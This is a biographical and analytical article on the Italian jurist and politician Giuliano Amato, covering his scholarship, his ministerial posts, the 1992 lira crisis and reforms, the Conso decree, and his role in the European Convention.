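# Giuliano Amato: jurist, prime minister, constitutional judge and chair of Italy's AI commission on news

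## Law professor, Socialist politician and minister

Giuliano Amato, born in Turin on 13 May 1938, is an Italian constitutional lawyer and politician. He led two Italian governments, ran the Treasury and the Interior Ministry, helped lead the drafting of a constitution for the European Union and sat for nine years on Italy's Constitutional Court. In October 2023, aged 85, he became the first chair of a government commission on artificial intelligence and the news media, and resigned three months later. He remains active in public life. Radio Radicale's *Saper leggere la nostra storia* (2026) records a lecture he gave in Rome on 25 November 2026 for the eightieth anniversary of the Republic.

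| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 1975–97 | Professor of comparative constitutional law, La Sapienza University, Rome |
| 1983–94 | Member of the Chamber of Deputies (lower house) |
| Aug 1983–Apr 1987 | Undersecretary in the prime minister's office |
| Jul 1987–Jul 1989 | Treasury minister; also deputy prime minister until April 1988 |
| Jun 1992–Apr 1993 | Prime minister |
| Nov 1994–Dec 1997 | Chair of the competition authority |
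| Oct 1998–May 1999 | Minister for institutional reforms |
| May 1999–Apr 2000 | Treasury minister |
| Apr 2000–Jun 2001 | Prime minister |
| 2001–06 | Senator |
| 2002–03 | Vice-president of the European Convention |
| May 2006–May 2008 | Interior minister; also a deputy |
| Sep 2013–Sep 2022 | Judge of the Constitutional Court; its president from January 2022 |
| Oct 2023–Jan 2024 | Chair of the AI commission |

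An Italian government needs the confidence of both houses of parliament. A single party hardly ever has a majority, so governments are coalitions and can fall if a partner leaves. In December 1999, the centre-left prime minister Massimo D'Alema resigned on the 18th after a quarrel among his allies, accepted a new mandate on the 20th and presented his new ministers to parliament on the 22nd. The Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto sommario e stenografico* (1999), the Chamber's record for 22 December, also records that the speaker sent a decree-law on road haulage to committee. The government can put a decree-law into force at once, but it lapses unless parliament converts it into law within 60 days.

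For the first half of Amato's career, one of these coalitions followed another without the opposition ever taking power. The other parties had agreed to keep the Communists, the second-largest party, out of government. The historian Scaglione (2026) notes that this in effect ruled out any alternation in power.

Amato's first government job was as undersecretary in the prime minister's office. Undersecretaries are junior members of the government, ranking below ministers, who may delegate some of their work to them. The undersecretary in the prime minister's office is the only one who attends cabinet, according to a guide to Italian government by ACCA, a technical publisher.

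The Constitutional Court, which can strike down laws, has 15 judges who each serve nine years. The President of the Republic names five, parliament elects five and the highest courts elect five. The judges choose their own president, and in January 2022 all fourteen of Amato's colleagues voted for him, Bianconi (2022) reported in the newspaper Corriere della Sera.

### The scholar of weak government

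Amato graduated in law from Pisa in 1960 and then earned a master's in comparative law at Columbia University. Dizie's *Amato, Giuliano*, an entry in a historical dictionary of European integration, dates the master's to 1963, while two university biographies, Sapienza's *Giuliano Amato* and the EUI's *Prof. Giuliano Amato*, date it to 1962. He qualified as a university teacher in 1964, taught at Modena, Perugia and Florence, and in 1975 took a chair at La Sapienza, which he held for 22 years.

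Amato's early work was on personal liberty, the subject of his *Individuo e autorità nella disciplina della libertà personale* (1967). He argued that the law has to protect liberty against private power as well as against the state. Gallo (2025), in *Giuliano Amato nella cultura e nelle istituzioni italiane ed europee*, singled this out as Amato's particular contribution. Gallo, himself a former president of the Constitutional Court, was giving the speech for a prize to Amato, so his purpose was to praise him. Thirty years after the 1967 work, Amato applied the same idea to monopolies.

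In the 1970s he turned to the question of why Italy was so badly governed. *Economia, politica e istituzioni in Italia* (1976) described a style of rule he called *spartitorio*, from the verb for sharing out, in which governments with no programme of their own gave public resources to each organised interest in turn, because refusing any of them might drive a partner out of the coalition. *Una Repubblica da riformare* (1980), a collection of his articles from the Socialist journal *Mondoperaio*, argued that the central institutions had to change so that a government could carry out a programme and voters could dismiss it if they disliked the result.

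It is doubtful that new rules could have changed much. As long as the other parties refused to govern with the Communists, voters had no alternative government to elect, whatever powers the constitution gave the one in office. Many on the left also distrusted any plan for a stronger executive, in a country where many people still remembered Mussolini's rule.

Amato has since worried about the opposite imbalance. After voters rejected a constitutional amendment on the judiciary in March 2026, he told Fiori (2026), in a La Repubblica interview titled *Ha vinto il no a riforme irrituali della nostra Carta*, that the method had been wrong because the government wrote the text and no member of parliament, even in the government's own majority, could change it. He still thought the constitution could be amended, and suggested that a small change would have a different result.

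### In and out of the Socialist Party

He joined the Italian Socialist Party (PSI), a centre-left party, in 1958, but sources differ on whether he stayed. By the usual account, he opposed the party's 1963 decision to govern with the Christian Democrats, left in 1964 for the Italian Socialist Party of Proletarian Unity (PSIUP), a breakaway party further to the left, and returned when it dissolved in 1972. Dizie lists him in the PSI from 1958 and records no break. The same entry lists him as head of the Budget Ministry's legislative office in 1967–68, under a Socialist minister in the kind of coalition the PSIUP existed to oppose. Perhaps he saw that as a lawyer's job rather than a political one, or perhaps his tie to the PSIUP was looser than the usual account suggests.

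By the mid-1970s he was certainly active in the PSI. He returned to the Budget Ministry in 1973–74 under Antonio Giolitti, a leader of the party's left, and helped to write the party's reform manifesto, the "Socialist project". From 1979 to 1981 he directed the research institute of the CGIL, Italy's largest trade union confederation. He at first belonged to the internal opposition to Bettino Craxi, party secretary from 1976, but gradually moved to Craxi's side. Institutional reform was their obvious common ground, since Craxi had made a "great reform" of the state his slogan and Amato had spent years working out what such a reform might contain. When Craxi became prime minister in August 1983, Amato, newly elected to parliament, became his undersecretary and one of his main advisers, staying until 1987.

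That closeness counted against him later, when the corruption inquiries of the 1990s ruined Craxi, though prosecutors never implicated Amato. Asked in 2024 why his name came up whenever Italy needed a stopgap prime minister, he said he presumed people credited him with technical ability and some familiarity with politics. But he added in *Il diritto e la politica* (Amato, 2024) that this combination had mostly made him the usual candidate for posts he never got, evidently because politicians had found solutions they trusted more.

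In old age Amato speaks warmly of the parties he grew up in. In an interview for the Vatican newspaper L'Osservatore Romano, extracts of which the site Dagospia ran on 7 July 2026 as *L'osservatore amato* (Sassi, 2026), he recalled that the old parties all had local networks. They used these to listen to people, but also to convince them of what had to be done and to hear and answer their objections. On this account, reaching a common view requires everyone to shift a little. Today's politicians, he said, read the polls, watch social media and agree with whoever they expect to vote for them. His example was politicians who immediately backed down when farmers drove their tractors in protest against green policies. In the past, he said, the two sides would have worked out together what the farmers stood to lose and how to make up for it. He wants more citizens' assemblies and more say for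 the young, and has endorsed a National Assembly for the Future that aims at both.

Gallo quotes Amato saying much the same at a meeting in Rimini some years before 2026, but his view in 1993 was very different. Announcing his resignation as prime minister to the Chamber on 21 April that year, Amato described Italy's parties as heirs of Fascism. He said Mussolini's regime had introduced the party that wins mass support by using public institutions, and the Republic had merely replaced one such party with several. *Il partito oltre il "secolo breve"* (Palano, 2013) sets out the speech and the reply of the philosopher Norberto Bobbio, who called it "the most anti-republican historical judgement" that anyone could have pronounced. Palano agrees that Amato stretched the facts, most plainly in claiming that the Republic continued what the Fascist years had begun, and adds in a note that he almost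 equated a single party with a system of several. But Palano accepts that both regimes put extraordinary faith in the party as the link between state and society, and that in both the party set out to educate people as well as to represent them.

Amato's two positions are partly compatible. In 1993 he condemned the way the parties had won support through patronage, and in 2026 he praised what they did with that support. But if people joined a party partly for the job or permit it could get them, the network that persuaded people depended on the patronage he had denounced, and nobody can now have one without the other.

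Cassese (2026), in *Democrazia e politica dell'istante*, puts party members at about 10 per cent of Italians in the 1950s, between four and five million people, and at no more than 2 per cent today. So the networks have gone, as Amato says, but membership figures don't show whether they had worked by argument or by favours. Palano had already warned in 2013 against a nostalgic picture of the mass party.

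### The Treasury and the banks

Amato's first ministry was the Treasury, which he led from July 1987 to July 1989. He wrote a memoir of this period, *Due anni al Tesoro*. Public debt was growing faster than the economy, and members of parliament amended the budget freely each autumn. A law of August 1988 required the government to present its targets in a planning document months before the budget, so that parliament would set the totals before debating individual items. The procedure lasted for two decades but did little to curb the debt, which kept rising into the 1990s.

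The banks were a harder problem, and his solution mattered more. Public bodies controlled most of Italian banking. Many of the savings banks and the big public-law banks had no shareholders, so they could not raise capital on the market or easily merge. Local politicians had a lot of influence over who ran them. European rules were about to open the Italian market to foreign competitors.

Amato's scheme avoided selling the public banks outright, which would have raised the question of who owned them and which parliament was unlikely to approve. Each bank would transfer its banking business to a new joint-stock company and keep the shares. The old institution, now a shareholder with charitable purposes, soon became known as a banking foundation. His successor Guido Carli took the scheme through parliament as Law 218 of July 1990, with tax relief for banks that converted.

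The 1990 reform succeeded in producing mergers, and Italy's largest banking groups today grew out of the companies it created. At first, however, it privatised the banks only in form. The foundations had to keep a majority of the shares, so the local authorities that named many of the foundations' board members still had influence over the banks. Critics saw this as the old political control with an extra layer added. Parliament lifted the majority rule in 1994 and passed a further reform in 1998 that required the foundations to give up control of their banks. Amato had made it possible to sell the banks but left the selling to others, which was probably the most he could have achieved in 1990.

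### Policing monopolies

From November 1994 to December 1997 Amato chaired the competition authority, which parliament had set up only in 1990. The speakers of the two houses appoint its members, so it does not answer to any minister. This independence mattered because the state owned many of the monopolies it policed. In January 1995 the authority found that the state-controlled telephone company had abused its dominant position by refusing to lease lines to Telsystem, a small firm that wanted to sell telephone services to closed groups of business customers.

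In *Antitrust and the Bounds of Power* (1997), which he wrote in office, Amato considers what such an authority is for. He starts from what he calls a dilemma of liberal democracy. Private economic power may grow until it threatens other people's freedom, so the state must be able to check it, but a state strong enough to do so may itself become the threat. Competition law tries to limit both private and state power. Amato traces two traditions in it. The American one began with a suspicion of large concentrations of power, but by the 1980s, under the influence of Chicago economists, it had narrowed to the single test of whether a practice makes the market less efficient. The European one, which owed much to German liberals who had watched cartels prosper under the Nazis, kept the dispersal of power as an aim in itself.

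Amato sympathizes more with the second tradition, though he takes efficiency seriously. Gallo sums up his position as limiting economic power without denying it. A follower of the Chicago school would answer that efficiency can at least be estimated, whereas the official in charge decides what counts as "too much power". That objection has some force on Amato's own terms, because a vague test gives public officials more discretion, which is the other half of his dilemma. Amato knowingly accepts this risk in the book. He thinks a firm can charge low prices now and still be able to decide later who else may trade.

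### Back at the Treasury, 1999–2000

Biographies disagree about whether Amato's second spell at the Treasury began in D'Alema's first government or his second, formed in December 1999. Official papers suggest it began in May 1999, during the first. The Presidenza della Repubblica's *Decreto del Presidente della Repubblica 21 ottobre 1998* (1998) makes Amato a minister without portfolio, a full cabinet member with no ministry of his own, and gives the Treasury to Carlo Azeglio Ciampi. On 13 May 1999, according to the Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto sommario* (1999), parliament elected Ciampi President of the Republic, which left the Treasury vacant. By July newspapers were calling Amato Treasury minister, and he was reappointed in December.

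Pensions were in the news in July 1999. Amato had spoken about them in parliament, and the labour minister, Cesare Salvi, complained of "too much oratory" and insisted there was no cause for alarm. L'Unità's *Pensioni, Salvi critica Amato* (1999) reports that D'Alema played down the disagreement, saying that his ministers had different sensibilities, that Amato had not threatened to resign, and that talks could wait until September.

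The budget that followed was mild. Alvaro (1999), in *Un anno nel segno del governo D'Alema*, put it at 15,000 billion lire (about €7.7 billion) with no tax rises. Her newspaper, L'Unità, described it in a headline as the first without taxes or cuts, though the paper was close to D'Alema's party and had good reason to be pleased. For Amato the result was more mixed, because a budget without cuts also left the pension question for later. The budget got its final vote on 18 December, the day D'Alema resigned.

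### The Interior Ministry

Amato's last ministerial post was at the Interior, where he served from May 2006 to May 2008 in a centre-left government led by Romano Prodi. Much of his work in that post concerned immigration.

Under Italy's 1992 citizenship law, which still applies, most foreigners must live in the country for ten years before they can apply for citizenship, and children born there to foreign parents must wait until they are 18. In August 2006 the cabinet approved Amato's bill to cut the ten years to five and to make a child Italian at birth if a parent had lived legally in the country for five years. The centre-right opposition objected that it would grant citizenship before people had shown that they had integrated. Prodi's majority in the Senate was tiny, other business came first, and the bill lapsed when the legislature ended early in 2008. A referendum in June 2025 on cutting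 the residence requirement to five years failed because too few people voted.

In August 2006 a federation of Italian Muslim organisations bought newspaper space to compare Israeli military operations with Nazi massacres. Amato responded by proposing the charter of values, a statement of principles that communities of immigrant origin could subscribe to, and asked a committee of jurists and scholars of Islam to draft it. He issued it by ministerial decree in April 2007. It covers the equality of men and women, religious freedom and monogamy, and rejects clothing that hides the face. Some legal scholars asked what force a minister's document could have beside the constitution, and why newcomers, especially Muslims, should sign up to principles that already bound everyone. The charter had almost no force until 2012, when a later government's "integration agreement" began to require new immigrants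 to declare that they accepted it.

The expulsion decree was a response to the murder of Giovanna Reggiani. A man attacked her near a railway station in Rome on 30 October 2007, and she died two days later. The suspect was a Romanian living in a nearby camp. Romania had joined the European Union that January, so the ordinary rules for deporting foreigners no longer applied to its citizens. Within days the government issued a decree-law that let prefects, its representatives in the provinces, expel EU citizens for urgent reasons of public security.

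The right called the decree too weak. Human rights groups said it exposed Romanians and Roma to collective punishment for one man's crime, and the European Parliament reminded Italy that EU law allows expulsion only for a person's own conduct. The decree did refer to individual conduct, and the objection was more to its haste and timing than to its wording. The decree failed in parliament. In the Senate, the government accepted an anti-discrimination clause that split its own majority and cited the wrong provision of an EU treaty. Rather than convert a faulty text into law, ministers let the decree lapse and issued another at the end of December. Prodi's government fell in January 2008, and the second decree also expired.

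## Prime minister in 1992–93 and 2000–01

Amato became prime minister on 28 June 1992, twelve weeks after an election that upset the old party balance. The Christian Democrats fell to 29.7 per cent in the Chamber, their lowest share ever, and the Northern League, which wanted self-government for the richer regions, went from two members of parliament to eighty. In Milan, prosecutors were uncovering a system of bribes and illegal party funds that Italians soon called *Tangentopoli*, or Bribesville. Craxi had hoped to lead the next government, but the inquiries were getting close to him, and the new President of the Republic, Oscar Luigi Scalfaro, instead appointed Amato, Craxi's former adviser. Amato had a majority of 16 seats, according to The Independent.

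The public finances were among the worst in Europe. Alacevich and Asso (2024), in *La travagliata strada verso l'euro*, put the 1991 deficit at 10.2 per cent of GDP and the debt at 101.2 per cent. Among the European Community's twelve members, only Greece had a bigger deficit. The Maastricht treaty, signed that February, set a deficit limit of 3 per cent of GDP for countries that wanted to join the single currency. Short-term interest rates were about 12 per cent. The Bank of Italy had built up large foreign currency reserves, but it would spend half of them by mid-September. Yet when Amato asked parliament for a vote of confidence, the debate hardly touched on economics. His Treasury minister, Piero Barucci, recalled that members talked about party funding.

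### The attack on the lira

Under the Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM), European governments agreed a central rate for each currency and kept it within a band on either side. The lira had been in the narrow band, 2.25 per cent each way, since January 1990. If it sank to its floor, about 765 lire to the German mark, the Bank of Italy and Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, both had to buy lire, in principle without limit. The Bank of Italy paid for the lire with foreign currency from its reserves or on credit from other central banks.

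In early July 1992, a trader who doubted that the lira's exchange rate would hold could borrow lire at about 12 per cent a year and sell them for marks that earned 9.75 per cent. One trader put the cost of this bet at half a per cent every two months, or 5 million lire on a billion. If governments devalued the lira by 7 per cent in that time, the trader could buy back the billion lire and have about 70 million left over. The bet was therefore worth making if he thought the chance of a devaluation was more than about one in fourteen. Each sale of lire also drained the reserves further and made a devaluation more likely.

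The usual defence is to raise interest rates, so that borrowing lire costs more. On 4 September the Bank of Italy raised its discount rate, the rate at which it lends to banks, to 15 per cent, and l'Unità (1992) reported some relief for the lira the following Monday. But three extra points a year add only half a point over two months, too little to deter someone expecting to make 7 per cent. Traders also knew that higher rates hurt the state. Its debt was as large as a year's GDP, so each extra point would eventually add about 1 per cent of GDP to its interest bill.

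Danish voters set off the selling by rejecting the Maastricht treaty on 2 June. President Mitterrand then called a French referendum on the treaty for 20 September, which gave speculators a date by which its fate would be settled. Barucci later compared that date to a pistol held to the lira's temple.

On 4 July Amato discussed an immediate devaluation with Barucci and with Ciampi, then governor of the Bank of Italy. Ciampi said there would be no better moment, because a new government could blame its predecessors. But he advised against it, as lenders abroad might conclude that Italy was giving up on financial discipline. Amato decided to hold the exchange rate. Barucci wanted a devaluation of nearly 20 per cent, but Alacevich and Asso think the Bank of Italy probably foresaw that the other governments would never agree to one that large. A small devaluation was also risky, since traders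 might then wait for another.

Amato appealed to the nation on television on 4 September but announced no new measures, for which Eugenio Scalfari, the editor of La Repubblica, attacked him. European finance ministers and central bankers met in Bath over the next two days but reached no agreement. The Germans offered to lower their interest rates gradually if the other countries accepted a general realignment of currencies, and the others refused. On 9 September, *Italians crack down on tax-dodgers in effort to rescue lira* (Clough, 1992) reported, Amato asked for the power, for three years, to act in economic emergencies without parliament's approval. This was a drastic version of the stronger executive he had advocated as a scholar. Scalfaro and parliament rejected the plan. Scalfaro turned it down again the following week, in a meeting that l'Unità's *Amato ad un passo dalle dimissioni*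 (1992) described as tense, amid rumours, later denied, that Amato would resign.

By then the lira had fallen. On Sunday 13 September governments devalued it by about 7 per cent against the other ERM currencies, lowering the lira by 3.5 per cent and raising the others by the same amount. The Independent's *The Sterling Crisis* reported that within days the lira was below its new floor of 820.68 to the mark, although the Bank of Italy sold another 1.16 billion marks. On the 15th the Bundesbank's president, Helmut Schlesinger, told two newspapers that a realignment was still needed. Sterling left the ERM on the 16th and the lira on the 17th. L'Unità (1993) noted that by late February 1993 a mark cost almost 1,000 lire. The lira had lost nearly a quarter of its value against the mark, more than Barucci had wanted in July, and Italy had spent half its reserves trying to prevent the fall.

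Economists still disagree about how much of the 1992 currency crisis was Italy's fault, according to *Imported or home grown*, a review published by the Banque de France three decades later. Some blame Italy's debt and deficit. Others think a speculative attack can break an exchange rate that would otherwise have held, a view Richard Portes takes in London Business School's *ERM's 1992 crisis offers lessons for today*. In *The Lira and the Pound in the 1992 Currency Crisis*, Fratianni and Artis (1996) reject the idea that short-sighted speculation simply overrode the fundamentals, and trace the crisis to a shared loss of belief in European political and monetary union. Eichengreen and Wyplosz surveyed currency traders soon after the crisis, and almost 70 per cent of the replies named the Bundesbank's tight policy as the main trigger.

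Italy's debts had been huge for years, so they explain why traders targeted the lira better than they explain why it happened that September. Amato had foreseen part of the problem. In a memorandum of February 1988, as Treasury minister, he complained that Germany left the weaker countries to do all the adjusting, and he proposed a European central bank. Yet in July 1992, knowing that the system worked this way, he still risked the reserves on it.

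### The levy, the state companies and the wage pact

The government had acted to reduce the deficit before the currency crisis peaked. Decree-law 333 of 11 July, which parliament converted into law on 8 August, was the core of a package worth about 30 trillion lire (€15.5 billion). It included a one-off property tax and the measure for which many Italians still remember Amato, a levy of 0.6 per cent on the balance of every bank and post office account on 9 July. Because that date had already passed, savers could not avoid the levy by emptying their accounts. The banks deducted the money directly.

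Giacomo Cea, a Roman account holder, sued to get his money back, and the case reached the Constitutional Court. The tax judges who referred it argued that the levy took the same share from everyone, fell mostly on small savers while larger fortunes were held in better investments, and taxed money that was only passing through an account. In a related case, judges in Genoa gave the examples of a mortgage loan that had just arrived and the funds a notary holds to pay a client's taxes. Someone who received a loan of 100 million lire on 9 July owed 600,000 lire on money they had to repay.

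The Corte costituzionale upheld the levy in *Sentenza 143/1995* (1995). It reasoned that parliament may tax any sign of wealth so long as the choice is not arbitrary, that the rate was low and the tax would not recur, and that the constitution requires the tax system as a whole to be progressive, not each tax in it. It left account holders to settle with whoever really owned the money. It gave no real answer to the complaint about small savers, because the referring judges had not said which rule for other investments they wanted to use as a comparison. The levy was lawful, but the objection that it fell on the wrong people stands. The levy's great advantage was speed, since a fairer wealth tax would have taken months to assess, giving savers time to move their money.

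The same decree-law turned the big state holdings, including the industrial group IRI, the oil company ENI and the electricity company ENEL, into joint-stock companies with the Treasury as shareholder. Until then they had been public bodies without shares, and the governing parties had divided the top jobs among themselves. As with the banks, Amato changed the legal form first, and sales were slow. Paolo Battistuzzi, a Liberal whose party was in the coalition, told the Chamber in April 1993 that the government had good principles on privatisation but had been left "hanging in the air". According to the Camera dei deputati's *Resoconto stenografico* (1993), he feared that the sum expected from sales would turn out to be zero. The large sales began under Amato's successors.

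On 31 July the government, employers and the three main union confederations signed a pact that ended the *scala mobile*, or escalator, which had raised wages automatically with prices since the 1940s. The pact also suspended pay bargaining within companies until the end of 1993, and gave workers a flat 20,000 lire a month in exchange. The escalator had made devaluation almost useless, because a weaker lira raised import prices and then wages, and exporters soon lost their advantage as their costs rose. When the lira fell six weeks after the pact, wages no longer rose automatically with prices.

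The agreement left workers' wages unprotected if prices jumped. Bruno Trentin, who led the CGIL, signed it against his union's instructions because he feared that a refusal would bring down the government during a financial crisis. He then offered his resignation. That autumn, demonstrators threw bolts and coins at union leaders.

### The autumn budget and the four reforms

On 17 September, the day the lira left the ERM, Amato presented a budget package of 93 trillion lire. *The Sterling Crisis* (Clough, 1992) breaks it down into 43 trillion of savings, 42 trillion of extra revenue and about 7 trillion from selling two state companies. The deficit was heading for 160 trillion that year. The government froze public employees' pay and withdrew some free health care from better-off families. *Decreto Legge n° 384 del 19 settembre 1992* (1992) suspended pensions drawn before the normal retirement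 age but exempted some groups, such as newspaper workers covered by an earlier law on publishing. The government also froze existing pensions for a year.

Parliament had refused Amato general emergency powers, but in October it gave him something more limited and more useful. Law 421 of 1992 authorised the government to rewrite the rules in four fields within set principles and deadlines:

- **Pensions.** The retirement age in the private sector would rise in steps from 60 to 65 for men and from 55 to 60 for women. Pensions would depend on pay over a longer stretch of working life, and for new workers on the whole of it, and would then rise with prices rather than wages.
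- **Health.** Local health units became public enterprises under a manager chosen by the region, and the regions had to cover overspending.
- **Public employment.** Most state employees moved to contracts under ordinary labour law. Ministers were to set goals and leave management to officials.
- **Local finance.** Town councils got a property tax of their own.

Battistuzzi, an ally, gave the government "historic merit" for these reforms, which he thought had removed the structural causes of runaway spending. He was too optimistic. The Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, put the adjustment after the ERM exit at almost 6 per cent of GDP and found that even this only slowed the growth of debt relative to output. Lenders were not yet convinced either, and ten-year government bonds yielded an average of 13.85 per cent in the last quarter of 1992, almost nine points above inflation.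 The debt kept rising until it passed 120 per cent of GDP in 1994.

The longer-term results look better. Such a fall in the currency would normally have pushed up inflation, but it was down to about 4 per cent by 1994. The wage pact helped, although a recession in 1993 also held prices down. In *Social Security and Households' Saving*, Attanasio and Brugiavini (2003) compared groups of workers whom the pension reform affected to different degrees, and found that those who lost more of their expected pension saved more, especially between the ages of 35 and 45. But Amato had only suspended early retirement, and later governments had to address it again. Alacevich and Asso call the crisis a blessing in disguise because it forced Italy to prepare seriously for the euro, though they say the country recovered its credibility mostly from 1995.

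### The Conso decree

Meanwhile, prosecutors were arresting politicians and businessmen almost daily. In February 1993 Amato told parliament that a "political response" was coming, perhaps by decree. On 5 March the cabinet approved a set of measures under the name of the justice minister, Giovanni Conso, a former president of the Constitutional Court. The disputed measure was a decree-law on party funding.

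Scalfaro never signed the decree, so the official gazette never printed it, and summaries of it differ. According to magistrates who had to prepare for it, taking illegal party funds, then a crime punishable by up to four years in prison, would have become an administrative offence, and prosecutors would have had to send their files on it to the government's prefects. Some summaries say instead that the decree handed corruption inquiries to the police. Bribery would have remained a crime, but it overlapped with illegal funding in many cases, and Gerardo D'Ambrosio, who coordinated the Milan inquiry, expected "paralysis" while his office sorted and censored its papers. Mario Cicala, president of the magistrates' association, objected that prefects answered to the politicians they would be judging. He also found that the ban from office for offenders, which the government had presented as a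 central part of the decree, covered very few posts and would have let an offender stay in parliament.

On Sunday 7 March Scalfaro refused to sign the decree. His stated reason, according to The Independent's *Amato men meet amid wreckage*, was that Italians would vote on 18 April on whether to abolish state funding of parties, and the decree would have changed the law they were voting on. That could have cancelled the referendum, even if parliament then let the decree lapse. Radon (1993), in *Così Scalfaro si è convinto «Amato, devi fermarti»*, reports that people who saw Scalfaro that week found him open to a decree, though he wanted harsher terms, and that the mildness of the text and the public outcry together changed his mind. In Modena a few days later, Scalfaro insisted that he had never changed his view, according to l'Unità's *Scalfaro* (1993).

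Amato had to shout his defence over jeers in the Senate on 10 March. He argued that the courts could not cope with so many cases. He wanted a quicker procedure that would get guilty politicians out of public life and end the daily "casualty reports", and he quoted opponents who had asked for the same thing. *Amato survives after Senate scuffles* (Clough, 1993) describes a Northern League senator throwing fake banknotes with Craxi's face on them. The government won the vote 143 to 99.

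The environment minister, Carlo Ripa di Meana, who resigned over the decree, gave a very different account of Amato's motive. According to him, Amato told the cabinet that they had to stop the "club" of a 95 per cent referendum vote from falling on what was left of the parties, and that a decree was the only way. Ripa di Meana had broken with Amato and had reason to justify himself, but he was at the meeting, and other ministers could have denied the words he attributed to Amato.

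Amato's explanation has some support. The Senate had already approved a version of the text, and Battistuzzi, too, accused other parties of asking for such measures and then disowning them. But it does not explain the hurry, since a bill could have achieved the same thing after 18 April, and Conso himself came to think a bill more suitable. The narrow ban from office is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the aim was to remove offenders. Most likely Amato wanted both to relieve the courts and to save the parties from a humiliating vote, and misjudged how it would look for politicians to decriminalise their own offence by decree.

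Several more ministers resigned that spring, most because prosecutors were investigating them. The Independent reported that Amato stayed because he and Scalfaro wanted a government with full powers in place for the referendum. About 90 per cent voted to end the funding. Amato announced his resignation three days after the vote, and Ciampi succeeded him.

### The promise to leave politics

In the same Senate speech, Amato announced that he would withdraw from politics when his government ended, "whether it is in a day, a month or longer". He meant it as an example of how the political class had to change. He gave up his seat at the 1994 election and then chaired the competition authority, a public but not political post. In October 1998 he became a minister again, and critics have held the promise against him ever since.

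They have a point, because he had set no time limit and had offered his departure as a sign that he was not clinging to office. In his favour, he was out of parliament and government for more than four years, and other people asked him back. But that is true of many politicians who return, and he would have been wiser to promise less.

### Back in office, 2000–01

D'Alema staked his authority on the regional elections of 16 April 2000. The centre-right won eight of the fifteen regions that voted, including most of the north, and he resigned. His coalition wanted to avoid an early general election because it expected to lose, and its many parties could not easily agree on one of their own leaders. Amato belonged to none of them and already ran the Treasury. He took office on 26 April, about a year before the next election.

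The main constitutional change of that year gave new powers to the regions. As minister for institutional reforms, Amato had signed a government bill on the subject with D'Alema in March 1999, which parliament then rewrote. Until then the constitution had listed what regions could legislate on and left the rest to the state. The reform instead listed the state's exclusive powers and a set of shared powers, for which parliament sets the principles and the regions fill in the detail, and left everything else to the regions. The government could also no longer hold up a regional law before it took effect, and had to challenge it in the Constitutional Court instead.

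The weak point was the list of powers shared between state and regions, which included energy, major transport networks and ports. Nobody had defined where a principle ended and a detail began, and for years the resulting disputes took up much of the Court's time. The centre-left was also criticised for passing the reform with its own votes in March 2001, just before an election, which made it easier for later majorities to amend the constitution alone. Amato's complaint about the 2026 amendment does not apply to this reform, because parliament changed much of the government's text. Voters confirmed the reform on 7 October 2001 with 64 per cent in favour, on a turnout of only about a third.

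By then Amato was out of office. In the autumn of 2000 the coalition had chosen Francesco Rutelli, the mayor of Rome, to run against Silvio Berlusconi. Rutelli was 46, did better in the polls and was at ease on television. Berlusconi owned three national channels and was bound to fight much of the campaign on television. Amato had no party to campaign for him, and some on the left still associated him with Craxi. He stepped aside rather than divide the coalition. Berlusconi won in May 2001, and Amato took the Senate seat of Grosseto, in Tuscany, with 48.1 per cent of the vote.

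## Drafting Europe's constitutional treaty and judging Italy's laws

In December 2001, six months after Amato's second government ended, the European Union's heads of government, meeting at Laeken in Brussels, appointed him a vice-president of the European Convention. A year earlier, as prime minister, he had taken part in the Nice summit, where governments negotiated in private over how to run a larger Union and produced a treaty that few people admired. The Convention was an attempt to prepare the next treaty in public.

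### How the Convention worked

The Convention's mandate was a long list of questions in the European Council's *Laeken Declaration on the future of the European Union* (2001). They included who should do what in the Union, whether it needed so many kinds of legal act, and whether simplifying its four treaties might lead "in the long run" to a constitution. The Convention could answer with a set of options or, if it reached consensus, with recommendations, but the governments would take the final decisions at a conference of their own. The chairman, the former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, wanted a "broad consensus on a single proposal" (quoted in Kleine 2005) because governments would find one text harder to ignore than several options.

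Amato had already helped shape the mandate as one of five senior politicians who discussed the Belgian government's draft. His appointment was part of a compromise. France wanted Giscard as chair, while several governments preferred someone keener on European integration, such as Amato or the former Belgian prime minister Jean-Luc Dehaene. Giscard became chair, with Amato and Dehaene as his deputies.

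The Convention had 105 members: these three, 28 government representatives, 56 members of national parliaments, 16 members of the European Parliament and two European commissioners. Parliamentarians were a large majority. The thirteen candidate countries took part but could not block a consensus among the member states. Church observers who attended every plenary counted 26 sessions and more than 1,800 speeches, according to COMECE, CEC and EKD's *The evolution of a Constitution for Europe* (2003).

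Voting would have been awkward because every country had the same number of seats, so a majority of members could have represented a small minority of Europeans, and nobody could sensibly weight the votes of such a mixed body. Instead of voting, a steering group of twelve, the Praesidium, wrote draft articles, members proposed amendments, and the Praesidium redrafted until Giscard judged that no major part of the Convention was still opposed. He said consensus did not mean unanimity, but never defined it more closely. In June and July 2003 he declared the text adopted by consensus, although a group of Eurosceptics had issued a minority report and at least four governments had reservations.

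Amato and Dehaene both sat on the Praesidium. Dehaene handled relations with civil society and chaired the working group on foreign policy, while Amato chaired the groups on legal personality and on simplification. Political scientists disagree about how much the leadership mattered. Tsebelis and Proksch (2007), in *The Art of Political Manipulation in the European Convention*, argue that the Convention was able to produce a treaty because the Praesidium, and above all Giscard, controlled the agenda. *Leadership in the European Convention* argues that Giscard had less influence. He could shape the form of the text and some minor points, but governments bargained as usual over the powers of the institutions. If that is right, Amato's groups covered the subjects on which a chairman could achieve most, since few governments could tell in advance whether they would gain or lose from a simpler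 legal order.

### One legal person

Legal personality allows an organisation to sign treaties, join other organisations and go to court in its own name. The Maastricht treaty had created the European Union with three "pillars": the European Community, which ran the single market; foreign policy; and cooperation on policing and criminal law. Governments kept much more control over the last two. The Community had legal personality, but the treaties did not say whether the Union had it too. Agence Europe's *Amato urges for EU's legal entity status* (2002) reports that Amato described the result to the Convention as "dangerous uncertainty".

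The group considered either giving the Union a legal personality alongside the Community's or replacing the existing ones with a single personality. With two, both the Union and the Community would have to conclude any agreement that covered both trade and police cooperation, and the other country would have to work out which of them was responsible for each obligation. All but one of the members preferred a single personality. They also concluded that there was then little reason to keep separate treaties, and that preserving the pillars in a merged treaty would be "anachronistic". The European Convention (2002) published their report in October with a proposed article that read "The Union shall have legal personality."

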